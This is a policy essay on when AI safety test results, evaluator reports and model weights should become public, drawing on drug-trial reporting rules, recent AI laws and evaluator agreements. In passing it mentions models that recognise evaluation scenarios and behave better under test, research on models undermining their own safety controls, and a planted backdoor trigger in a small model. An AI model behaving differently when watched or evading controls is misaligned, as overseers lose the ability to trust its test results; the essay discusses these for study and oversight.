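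Daniel Gross studied a stricter delay in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023). During the Second World War, the patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications and lifted most of them when the war ended. The orders seem to have kept sensitive technology hidden, but they also reduced later inventions that built on the secret ones, and affected companies moved their patenting into other fields. These effects on genes and wartime inventions may not carry over exactly to AI, where researchers change topics quickly, but they suggest that the harm from a delay can continue after it ends.

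Independent rediscovery limits both the harm and the benefit of secrecy. The British mathematician Clifford Cocks invented a form of public-key encryption at the intelligence agency GCHQ in 1973. American researchers published the same method in 1977, but GCHQ didn't reveal his work until 1997. For those 20 years, the agency was mostly keeping secret who had thought of it first. Secrecy can also attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

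AI laboratories rediscover each other's work much faster. OpenAI launched o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. 130 days later, DeepSeek published a method that produced similar results, so a six-month embargo on OpenAI's method would have outlasted the secret. Suppose rivals take four months on average to rediscover a finding, with the same chance each month until they do. A six-month embargo would then give the developer about 3.1 months of real exclusivity on average, and a one-year embargo only 3.8. The second six months would add about three weeks of protection and make everyone who hadn't rediscovered the finding wait six months longer.

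A rival that rediscovers a finding may also keep it secret. Several large laboratories could then know the same method, each having paid to find it, while universities and small companies still did not know it. Those laboratories would lose very little by publishing on a set date, but none could be sure of this because none would know that the others had found the method too.

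## When should safety test results become public?

Test results are easier to publish on a schedule than research findings, because the tester can set the deadline and decide what to report before the test begins. US law has required this for most drug trials since 2007. Before then, companies could wait to see how a trial turned out before deciding whether to publish it.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with the FDA's reviews of 74 trials. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a way that made the drug look effective. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared successful, but the FDA had judged only about half of the 74 positive. This comparison was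 possible only because the FDA held results that the companies had not published.

### How a drug trial becomes public

Suppose a company tests a new migraine drug. It must register the trial on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and say what it will measure and when. It takes the last measurement of the main outcome on 1 March 2027, which the law calls the primary completion date. It must post the results within a year of that date, whether or not the drug worked.

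If the FDA hasn't yet approved the drug, the company can certify that it is seeking approval and report later. The results are then due 30 days after the FDA approves the drug or ends its review without approving it. The company must report within two years of the certification in any case, so even one that certifies on the last possible day has to report by 1 March 2030. A company that misses its deadline risks a fine of more than $10,000 a day.

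Many sponsors miss the legal deadline for reporting clinical trial results. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 1,722 (41%) on time and 964 late, and had not reported the other 1,523. The median trial took 424 days to report, 59 more than the law allows, and compliance had not improved since July 2018. Sponsors that ran many trials were far more likely to comply than those that ran few, and companies were more likely to comply than universities and hospitals, probably because large companies employ staff to do the paperwork.

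When the study came out, the FDA had never fined anyone under these rules. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general checked 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health whose results were due in 2019 or 2020, and found that only 35 had met the requirements. A clear legal deadline therefore gets a lot of results published, but many sponsors will ignore it if nobody enforces it.

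The EU has reduced how long sponsors of drug trials can delay publishing information. Its current rules require a summary of results within a year of a trial's end, but they originally let sponsors defer publishing other information and documents, in some cases for up to seven years. Regulators dropped these deferrals in June 2024. In exchange, they now publish fewer kinds of document, and sponsors can still redact personal data and commercial secrets. Publishing fewer documents on time is probably more useful than publishing more of them after the drug is already on sale.

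Records about individual patients are shared differently, because publishing them could reveal who took part. Researchers usually apply for access with a study plan, sign an agreement, and analyse the data on a secure system. Johnson & Johnson lets a group at Yale University decide who may use its trial data, so the company can't refuse a researcher for fear of the results.

Researchers with access to a study's underlying records can overturn its published result. In 2001 a journal article reported that the antidepressant paroxetine was safe and effective for teenagers. Le Noury and colleagues later examined the trial's records through the manufacturer's remote system, and reported in *Restoring Study 329* (2015) that the drug had worked no better than a placebo and had caused more harm. The correction took 14 years and required more than a summary of the results.

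### Registering an AI test

An AI developer has the same temptation to choose among its results. Suppose Larkfield tests whether its model refuses to help with hacking. The model's answers vary from run to run, and it passes 70% of the time. If Larkfield's staff run the test three times and report only the best result, they have a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of reporting a pass. This can happen without anyone lying if the staff assume that something went wrong in the runs that failed.

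A public register would make the failed runs visible. Before testing, Larkfield would record which model version it would test, how many times, with what tools and computing budget, and what score would count as dangerous. It could keep the questions secret by registering only a cryptographic hash of them, as Anthropic does for software flaws. Afterwards it would report every registered test, including any it abandoned.

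Some evidence suggests that requiring researchers to register a trial's main outcome in advance changes the results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when registration was required, only two did. Later treatments may also have been less likely to show a benefit because existing care had improved.

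| Drug trials | Possible AI equivalent | Where the comparison weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Register within 21 days of the first patient | Register tests before running them | A developer can quietly run a test first |
| Report within a year of the last measurement | Report by launch, or within weeks if staff already use the model | A model can be out of date within a year |
| Certify a delay while approval is pending | Certify a delay while repairing a flaw that the test exposed | Some flaws have no complete repair |
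| Share patient records with approved researchers | Share questions and transcripts with approved researchers | Transcripts can teach attackers how to misuse a model |

The first weakness is the most serious, because Larkfield can run a hacking test in an afternoon, see the result, and then register the test as if it were new. A company would struggle to run a drug trial in secret, since a trial needs hundreds of patients and often takes years. An outside evaluator with its own secret questions would be harder to game, because Larkfield couldn't rehearse the exact test.

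Evaluators can usually publish a safety test's result without its hazardous details. In 2025, for example, SecureBio and other groups introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. They did not publish the full set of questions, but they reported that OpenAI's o3 outperformed most expert virologists, scoring 44% while the experts averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities.

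### Why some questions have to stay secret

One reason to delay publishing AI tests is that developers train their models on text from the internet, so later models may have seen a published test's questions and answers. A high score could then reflect memory instead of ability. Drug trials don't have this problem, because publishing a trial's protocol doesn't improve a patient's blood pressure.

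Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested for contamination in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wrote roughly 1,200 new problems to match a popular public test in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time dropped very little. So contamination is real, but its effect varies by model.

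An evaluator can estimate it by comparing scores on published and unpublished questions. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, then

Old score = New score + *m* × (1 − New score)

A model that scores 70% on published questions and 60% on fresh ones has apparently memorised the answers to a quarter of the published questions it would otherwise have missed. This estimate works only if both sets are equally hard and the evaluator keeps some questions unpublished.

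Publishing the scenarios used to test a model's behaviour could make the tests less reliable, because a model trained on descriptions of a scenario may recognise it and behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI on how a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour.

But permanent secrecy hides mistakes in the test. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues checked by hand a sample of questions from MMLU, a widely used public exam for language models. They estimated that 6.5% of the exam's questions contained an error. In the virology section, they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked. If the exam had been secret, developers and regulators might have relied on its virology scores for years.

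The usual compromise is to publish questions once they are retired from the test. LiveBench, a public benchmark, regularly replaces its questions and holds back the newest ones. But the evaluator decides when to retire questions, which creates the same weakness as letting a developer decide when to retire a model. An evaluator embarrassed by its errors could keep them hidden by never retiring the test. A publication deadline would fix this. For example, the evaluator could publish and replace a fifth of its harmless questions each year, so that none stayed secret for more than five years. Dangerous questions would go only to approved researchers.

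None of this is a reason to delay publishing the scores. Larkfield can report on launch day that its model got 61% on a secret test without revealing any answers that future models could learn.

### Deadlines in California, New York and Europe

Governments have begun to require AI developers to report test results, mostly at launch. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When they launch a new frontier model, these companies must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

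New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law but gives companies less time to report safety incidents. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The White House has a testing framework but has not published it.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
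| Test results | Public summary by launch | Much as in California | Full report to the EU's AI Office by launch, or in some cases up to 15 working days later |
| Serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | A version with redactions | Much as in California | A summary, where this is needed to assess or reduce risk |
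| Unredacted version | The company keeps it for five years | Much as in California | The AI Office has access to it |

SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company that redacts must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. This is better than an unexplained gap, but the redaction has no end date. The company must keep the full text for five years and may then delete it, even if no one outside the company has read it.

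The EU's arrangement gives regulators more information and everyone else less. Officials see the full report almost immediately, but the public may never see more than a summary. Neither system delays disclosure in the sense used here, because neither sets a date for publishing the withheld part.

The laws also leave developers a lot of freedom over what to test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies and noted that new legislation builds these frameworks into its reporting requirements. Since each company writes its own framework, two companies can obey the same law and publish results that aren't comparable. SB 53 also does not require a company to register its tests beforehand or report every run, so Larkfield could run its hacking test three times and summarise only the run that went well.

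### What outside evaluators may publish

Readers who can't see all the evidence may still trust someone who has seen it. In 2026, several AI companies let outside evaluators work with confidential material, on terms that changed quickly.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran a pilot with several companies in the spring. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. It added statements about whether redactions had affected its conclusions. It also offered the companies a "silent exit option", and acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had shaped this choice. A company that can leave quietly after seeing how an assessment is likely to turn out has much the same freedom as a drug company before 2007. Registering the assessment and the companies'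 names at the start would remove that freedom.

That autumn METR reviewed the misalignment section of an Anthropic risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it entirely. Anthropic did neither, but readers had only METR's word for this, and an evaluator that knows its review can be vetoed may write more cautiously.

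Newer agreements are more generous to evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff were getting access similar to an employee's. The company said it was not publishing everything because some information would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto the six evaluators' conclusions. It can still require narrow redactions of sensitive findings.

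OpenAI followed in November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure periods before publication and lets the company redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A short delay makes sense for a flaw in the safeguards, but much less sense for a finding that OpenAI's own tests are poor, because users can't protect themselves until they know about it.

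| Arrangement in 2026 | What the evaluator could see | The company's power over the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of misalignment risk at Anthropic, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redaction and veto, neither used |
| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November | Internal data and interviews with staff | Redaction of any non-public information |
| METR's six staff inside Anthropic, from October | Access similar to an employee's | Narrow redactions, no veto |
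| Four groups at OpenAI, from November | Material within an agreed scope | Redactions and requests for delay |

A right to publish is of little use if the evaluator sees too little to reach a conclusion. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the actual programme as much more restrictive. Apollo had planned to spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models undermine their own safety training or controls. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by early December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the project, possibly so far that Apollo could not reach a definite finding. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said the company had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a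 mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

The public heard about this dispute within three weeks of the announcement. Apollo had insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". This right seems valuable because it doesn't require the developer to reveal trade secrets, and without it readers might have waited until spring for a report and then taken the omission of some subjects as good news.

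Evaluators don't need permission to test a model that anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models. Companies took part in 12 of them, and the other three covered open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen. So delaying the release of weights also delays testing that the developer can't control.

### The redacted evidence on Anthropic's research speed

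METR's November assessment is the best example so far of a report with a public conclusion but mostly unpublished evidence. METR examined whether AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's models. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors could gain capabilities faster than outsiders can assess them.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study by a METR team. The team examined internal scores for released and unreleased models, as well as computing, staffing and survey data, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to help from AI.

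METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by explaining that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help competitors move faster. METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they were meant to protect.

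The evidence that remained public leaves a lot of room for doubt. The main analysis of benchmark scores found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. Adding models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. From the public evidence alone, readers can be fairly sure that Anthropic sped up, but not that it doubled its pace. METR's confidence in a figure near two comes partly from material nobody else can check, and METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

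Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the speed-up from continuing. Legislators would especially want to see that analysis, because whether a doubled pace is a brief jump or the start of something much faster depends largely on those bottlenecks. METR reported that it had found no clear ones.

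Anthropic's public report had already given a slightly different picture from the private one. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close to two Anthropic thought the figure might be. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

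The public learned this on 5 November. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covered events only up to 15 July, so 113 days had passed. That is quick by the standards of drug trials but slow for a company that may be improving its models twice as fast as before.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. This is a better argument than the usual appeal to trade secrets, since people who worry about the pace of AI should not want every company to learn how to double it. But it justifies hiding methods much better than hiding measurements, because competitors would learn little more from the number 1.97 than from the word "twice".

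A company can also leave evidence out of a report, so that there is nothing to redact. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the same risk relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR found no specific redactions to comment on there and did not review whether the omissions were appropriate. In its original review, METR (2026) judged the evidence inadequate to support the report's conclusion, although it agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". A reader of the summary couldn't have spotted that mistake, so a rule on redactions has to cover omissions as well.

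### Who should hold the full version, and when should it open?

METR is an obvious candidate to hold the full version, because its staff have already seen the evidence and it has experience handling confidential information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR also takes no payment for its assessments.

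But METR depends on companies for access, so it has reason not to annoy them. It now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and each has reason to worry that METR's staff might pass its information to the other. METR also can't settle a disagreement about its own judgment. If another expert doubts that Anthropic's pace has doubled, METR can only repeat that it has seen the evidence.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a deeper reason not to leave the matter to evaluators. They have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Accountants do have settled standards, so two of them checking the same company's books should reach nearly the same answer. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that nobody can develop such standards for AI while everyone relies on judgments they can't examine.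 On this view, delay does more harm in a young science than in a mature one, because other researchers need the evidence to find out which methods work.

A regulator should therefore hold a copy of the full report too. Turner's study was possible because the FDA still had the full trial results years after the companies chose not to publish them. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the unredacted METR report. That might work once, but a subpoena depends on political interest, and a congressional committee isn't a very safe place for training secrets. A regulator that automatically received the full report on publication day could develop secure storage and expert staff. It could also ask a second evaluator to check the first one's reading of the redacted parts, which would address doubts about that reading without publishing anything.

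How long each redaction lasts should depend on the reason for it. There is little reason to keep a measurement such as the rate of acceleration secret, so it could be public immediately. A flaw in Anthropic's safeguards could stay redacted until the company has fixed it, or for a set number of weeks. Employees' names in interview notes could stay redacted permanently.

Training methods are the hardest case because disclosing them might speed up other companies. If rivals again take four months on average to rediscover a method, there is a 78% chance that a given rival will have found it within six months. METR's redacted passages about methods could then become public on 5 May 2027, unless the regulator accepted new evidence that a particular passage was still dangerous. The company that wants secrecy would have to justify it, much as government agencies must justify keeping records secret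 under automatic declassification.

The conclusion a company publishes also has to match the one it gives the regulator. The company may have good reasons to withhold its evidence, but it's hard to think of a good reason to tell the regulator "plausibly more than two" and the public "not yet two".

Strict disclosure rules could discourage testing. A drug company has to run trials before it can sell a drug, so it can't avoid bad publicity by not testing. But Anthropic chose to give METR access, and Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary for getting a report. If every confidential finding became public after six months, the next company might decline the assessment or ask its staff to write less down. A duty to publish therefore works only alongside a duty to test, with a minimum list of tests that the developer doesn't choose. SB 53 comes close, since it makes large developers publish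 and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, but those developers still choose the tests themselves.

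## Which delay rules have been proposed for model weights?

Several researchers and officials have proposed rules for delaying the release of model weights. Some would set a schedule. Others would let a developer publish once a foreign rival has released an equally good model, once society has defences, or once the government has had time to examine the model. None of these proposals would require a developer to publish a frontier model's full weights after a set number of months. Nearly all of them cover only when a developer may publish, so it could comply with them without ever publishing.

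Larkfield is again the test case. Suppose its model has a trillion parameters, is unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software, and is ready to launch on 1 August 2027. A Chinese open model matches it on 1 December. On 1 June 2028, independent testers conclude that hospitals can withstand attackers who have the weights. Larkfield wants to publish the weights on the first day it can.

### A small model on a fixed schedule

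Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, come closest to proposing a compulsory publication date. They would require any laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it one to three months later. The analog would have a similar design, the same training data and 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, and would learn partly by imitating the large model. Participation would be voluntary for the first year and compulsory after that. The delay would give laboratories time to check that nobody can use the analog to extract the large model's dangerous abilities or to practise attacks on the large model.

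Larkfield would have to publish an analog with 5 to 50 billion parameters between 1 September and 1 November 2027, but it could keep the trillion-parameter model secret forever.

The analog is meant for safety research, and Upadhyay and colleagues expect methods developed on it to work on the large model too. In one experiment they cite, researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters, then found an adjustment to its internal activity that disabled the trigger. A translated version of the adjustment reduced the trigger's success rate from about 100% to under 5% in models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. Another group moved similar adjustments from a 1-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter model.

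In these experiments the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, whereas Larkfield's model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. The methods may still transfer across that gap, but an analog that small could lack the hacking ability that outsiders most need to study.

The proposal would also cost more than Upadhyay and colleagues suggest. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, or roughly 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget. They allow 5,700 hours of chip time for the main training, but Meta reported 1.46 million hours for its Llama model of that size. At the prices in their estimate, that much chip time would cost about $18 million. Training on a fraction of the data would save most of this, but the proposal calls for the same data as the large model. A company that spends billions could still afford it,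 but a small one might not be able to.

A common objection to fixed terms is that a dangerous capability doesn't become safe with age. Upadhyay and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they rely on the analog's small size to limit the danger and use the wait only for checks. The objection does apply to a fixed term for full weights. If Larkfield had to publish everything after a year, it would publish on 1 August 2028, two months after hospitals were ready, but it would have to publish on the same date even if hospitals needed another two years. A fixed term makes sense for capabilities that rivals will probably match, or defenders will probably handle, before it ends. For other capabilities, someone needs the power to suspend the term.

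### A cap set by Chinese models

A US framework reported in July 2026 would have eased the release of American open models up to the level of the leading Chinese ones. Reflection AI, an American open-model developer, had already made a similar request, according to an account quoted in *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026). At a meeting on 9 June, its representative reportedly argued that the government's review programme should exempt open models based on their capabilities.

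The reasoning behind such a cap is sound but limited. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model against what people can already get, since a model that only repeats cheap and accessible capabilities adds very little danger. This also partly answers the objection about age. Larkfield's model is as dangerous in December as in August, but by December an attacker can download an equivalent, so publishing Larkfield's weights adds much less danger.

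Larkfield could publish on 1 December 2027, when the Chinese model matches its own. Most recent estimates put the lag between open and closed models at two to eight months, and a match within that range would allow publication between 1 October 2027 and 1 April 2028. An American model already no better than the Chinese ones could be published immediately.

Officials would need to compare models separately on each dangerous skill, because an open model can nearly catch up on a general index while still trailing at hacking, as Kimi K3 did. The date would depend on the skill in which open models took longest to catch up.

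A strict cap also gives other countries' developers control over American releases. If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing, Larkfield's date would never arrive. If China adopted the same rule in reverse, neither country's developers could publish anything better than what already existed. Officials could loosen the cap by treating slightly better models as equal, but if each release could be 3% better than the last, ten releases would raise the permitted level by 34%. Tse and colleagues warn of this kind of accumulation, in which every release looks acceptable on its own.

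The cap is better for competition than a permanent ban, because Reflection could publish a model as good as Moonshot's without waiting. But an American open model could never be the best one available, so businesses that wanted the best would keep choosing Chinese models. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the government should make safer American open models a national priority to avoid ceding the field to China, and the cap would work against that goal.

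### Waiting until society has defences

*Thoughts on open source AI*, an online essay from the time when Llama 2 was a leading open model, proposes that developers withhold weights until someone certifies that society can cope with the dangers, rather than until a set date. Evaluators would first work out what new kinds of serious harm people could do with the weights, including after fine-tuning them and with help from the best closed model. The developer would then disclose these dangers and work with others to reduce them, for example by distributing a tool that reliably detects AI-written phishing messages or by shutting down companies that sell synthetic DNA without checking orders. The essay leaves open who should do the certifying.

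Under this rule, Llama 2 could have been released immediately, because the essay's author thought it added no significant new danger. A model that taught people to build a weapon against which no defence is possible could never be released. Larkfield could publish its model on 1 June 2028, when the testers find that hospitals are ready. If the model could also guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, Larkfield would have to wait for defences against that too, and nobody could give a release date.

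This answers the objection about age most directly, because publication depends on better defences, not on how much time has passed. But a model can become more dangerous as it gets older. People may find better ways to fine-tune it, or combine it with a stronger system that did not exist when the evaluators tested it. The essay and a comment on it both raise this problem. The June 2028 certificate could turn out to be wrong in 2029, when nobody could withdraw the weights.

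The larger weakness is that the essay borrows from the disclosure of software flaws but drops the fixed deadline, so if defences take a decade, the developer waits a decade. Hospitals and DNA suppliers would have little reason to hurry, and the essay suggests that the government fine companies that neglect the work. A commenter doubts that anyone would do the work or issue the certificate without stronger incentives, and expects that only companies as large as Meta could afford the evaluations. One reply suggests covering only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, which would spare most small developers.

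The author endorses the plan only about halfway. The author writes that it amounts to "a ban on open source AI with extra steps" if models soon become capable of causing catastrophes that no defence can prevent. People who expect slower progress would see the same rule as a short evaluation followed by release. The two sides can therefore agree on the rule without agreeing on the forecast, but it works only if the certifier has to reach a decision. A duty to answer within 90 days would prevent a lack of staff from blocking release indefinitely.

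### Tiers that a model may never leave

Tse and colleagues, who include staff of Z.ai, propose a similar rule with three zones. Developers would publish green models in full, release yellow models in stages or only to vetted researchers, and suspend the release of red models. The zone depends on what attackers could do with the weights after hostile fine-tuning, who those attackers are, where people can run the model, and how well society could absorb the harm. If these factors change, the same weights can be red in August 2027 and green in June 2028.

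Z.ai followed roughly this process with its GLM-5.3 model. Citing dual-use risks, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access and opened a hosted service. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This shows that a company can use such a process and still publish. But Z.ai was judging its own model, and a company whose business depends on open weights has an interest in concluding that they are safe to release.

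Özcan and colleagues would also make a model's openness proportional to its demonstrated safety, with AI safety institutes developing the tests. If a model is dangerous but has clear scientific value, they suggest letting only approved researchers download it, as some medical databases already do with their data. They acknowledge that some future models may never be safe to release at any level of openness, which would leave most of the world without access.

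*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* explicitly states that weights in its frontier tier would never be publicly downloadable, though vetted organisations could use the models through a controlled service. The lowest tier contains deliberately limited models for education, which anyone may download. The middle tier is for research and business, with more identity checks as capability rises. An independent evaluation body would assess each model's capability, autonomy, field of use and safety record, and place it in the highest tier that any of these indicates.

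Larkfield's model would start in the frontier tier, so its weights would have no release date. The proposal is unclear about whether the model could later move to a lower tier. The frontier tier covers systems "at or near the frontier", and Larkfield's model will stop fitting that description within a year or two. But *MAIAM* also says that tests of dangerous capabilities should mostly decide the boundary, and the model's results on those tests won't fall as newer models appear. A boundary that moves with the frontier would eventually allow a dangerous model to be downloaded because more dangerous ones exist, while a fixed boundary would keep a growing share of useful models closed.

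Critics say a gap of this kind entrenches the leading companies. In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), Ben Brooks argues that if open models always trail, businesses and public agencies will depend on a few firms for their most capable tools, without being able to inspect or adapt them, which he calls "digital feudalism". He also objects to proposals in Congress to license only low-risk frontier models for open release, because the proposals would make it a crime to upload, or even download, an unlicensed model.

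Brooks is right that rules of this kind favour closed developers, which can comply by monitoring users or cutting them off. But how much the rules entrench those developers depends on how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones. A start-up that can download a model three months behind the best closed one can still compete for many customers, while a start-up facing a five-year gap would probably have to rent access to a closed model. The remedy is to give each restriction an expiry date and a way to appeal, and to allow a model's release when an equally dangerous substitute is already public.

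His argument that the evidence of harm is weak has become much less persuasive. In August 2025 he could write that the best models offered attackers only negligible advantages. Since then, Anthropic's partners have used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious software flaws, and OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. His practical suggestions remain more persuasive. He would accept compulsory outside evaluations before release, with the results shared with government institutes and the decision to publish explained in writing.

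### Thirty days for the government

In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump asked officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. By its own terms, the order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

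The order counts the 30 days back from the day trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. The government thus gets a period of exclusive access, followed by a defender-first window in which trusted partners have the model before the public does. The order doesn't set the length of that window, and it doesn't require the developer to publish weights or test results at the end of either period.

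The order's 30-day period was a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. If Larkfield gave the government its model on 1 August 2027, trusted partners would get it by 15 August under the 14-day proposal, 31 August under the order and 30 October under the draft. If Larkfield handed it over on 2 July, the 30 days would end by 1 August and would not delay an August launch.

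A month is probably enough to run a prepared set of hacking tests, but not to fix most of the flaws the model finds. The order's tests also cover only hacking, so a model could pass them and still be dangerous in biology.

Officials showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August. According to Axios, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the developer would store the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it, and limit its own employees' access. Limiting employees' access could hurt Larkfield more than the wait if its staff had been relying on the model since February.

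The framework excludes open models, although on safety grounds they need review more than hosted models do, because nobody can recall published weights. Larkfield could publish its weights on 1 August 2027 without any review, while a hosted version of the same model would fall under the 30-day process. The framework is voluntary, so Larkfield could decline that process, but declining would probably damage its relations with the government.

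There are reasons for the exemption, but they don't explain why an American company should skip the review when it publishes weights as powerful as those of a covered closed model. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says that a scheme based on voluntary cooperation was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration fears a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

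Officials seem to have had doubts from the beginning. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials at the same meeting told companies they might extend the framework to open weights. A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. Under that change, Larkfield's weights would come out on 31 August 2027 if it submitted them on the first. It is unclear whether officials made the change. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework would cover among the unanswered questions, because the White House had not published the framework.

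This secrecy also helps entrench incumbents. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only the big companies have read the rules, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A start-up can't plan a release around a rule it hasn't seen. The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but it has no comparable reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the length of the review.

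### Release dates from August 2027 to never

| Rule | What ends the wait | Length | Exceptions | Larkfield's full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small analog (Upadhyay and colleagues) | Time since the large model's launch | 1 to 3 months | Models below the frontier threshold | No date; analog by 1 November 2027 |
| Cap tied to Chinese models | An equally capable Chinese open model | As long as the lag | Models already at or below the Chinese level | 1 December 2027 |
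| Defences first (*Thoughts on open source AI*) | A certificate that society can cope | No limit | None needed for models that add no new danger | 1 June 2028 |
| Three zones (Tse and colleagues) | A fall in risk to an acceptable level | No limit | Earlier access for vetted researchers | About 1 June 2028 |
| Access tiers (*MAIAM*) | Reassignment to a lower tier | No limit | Hosted use by vetted organisations | No date |
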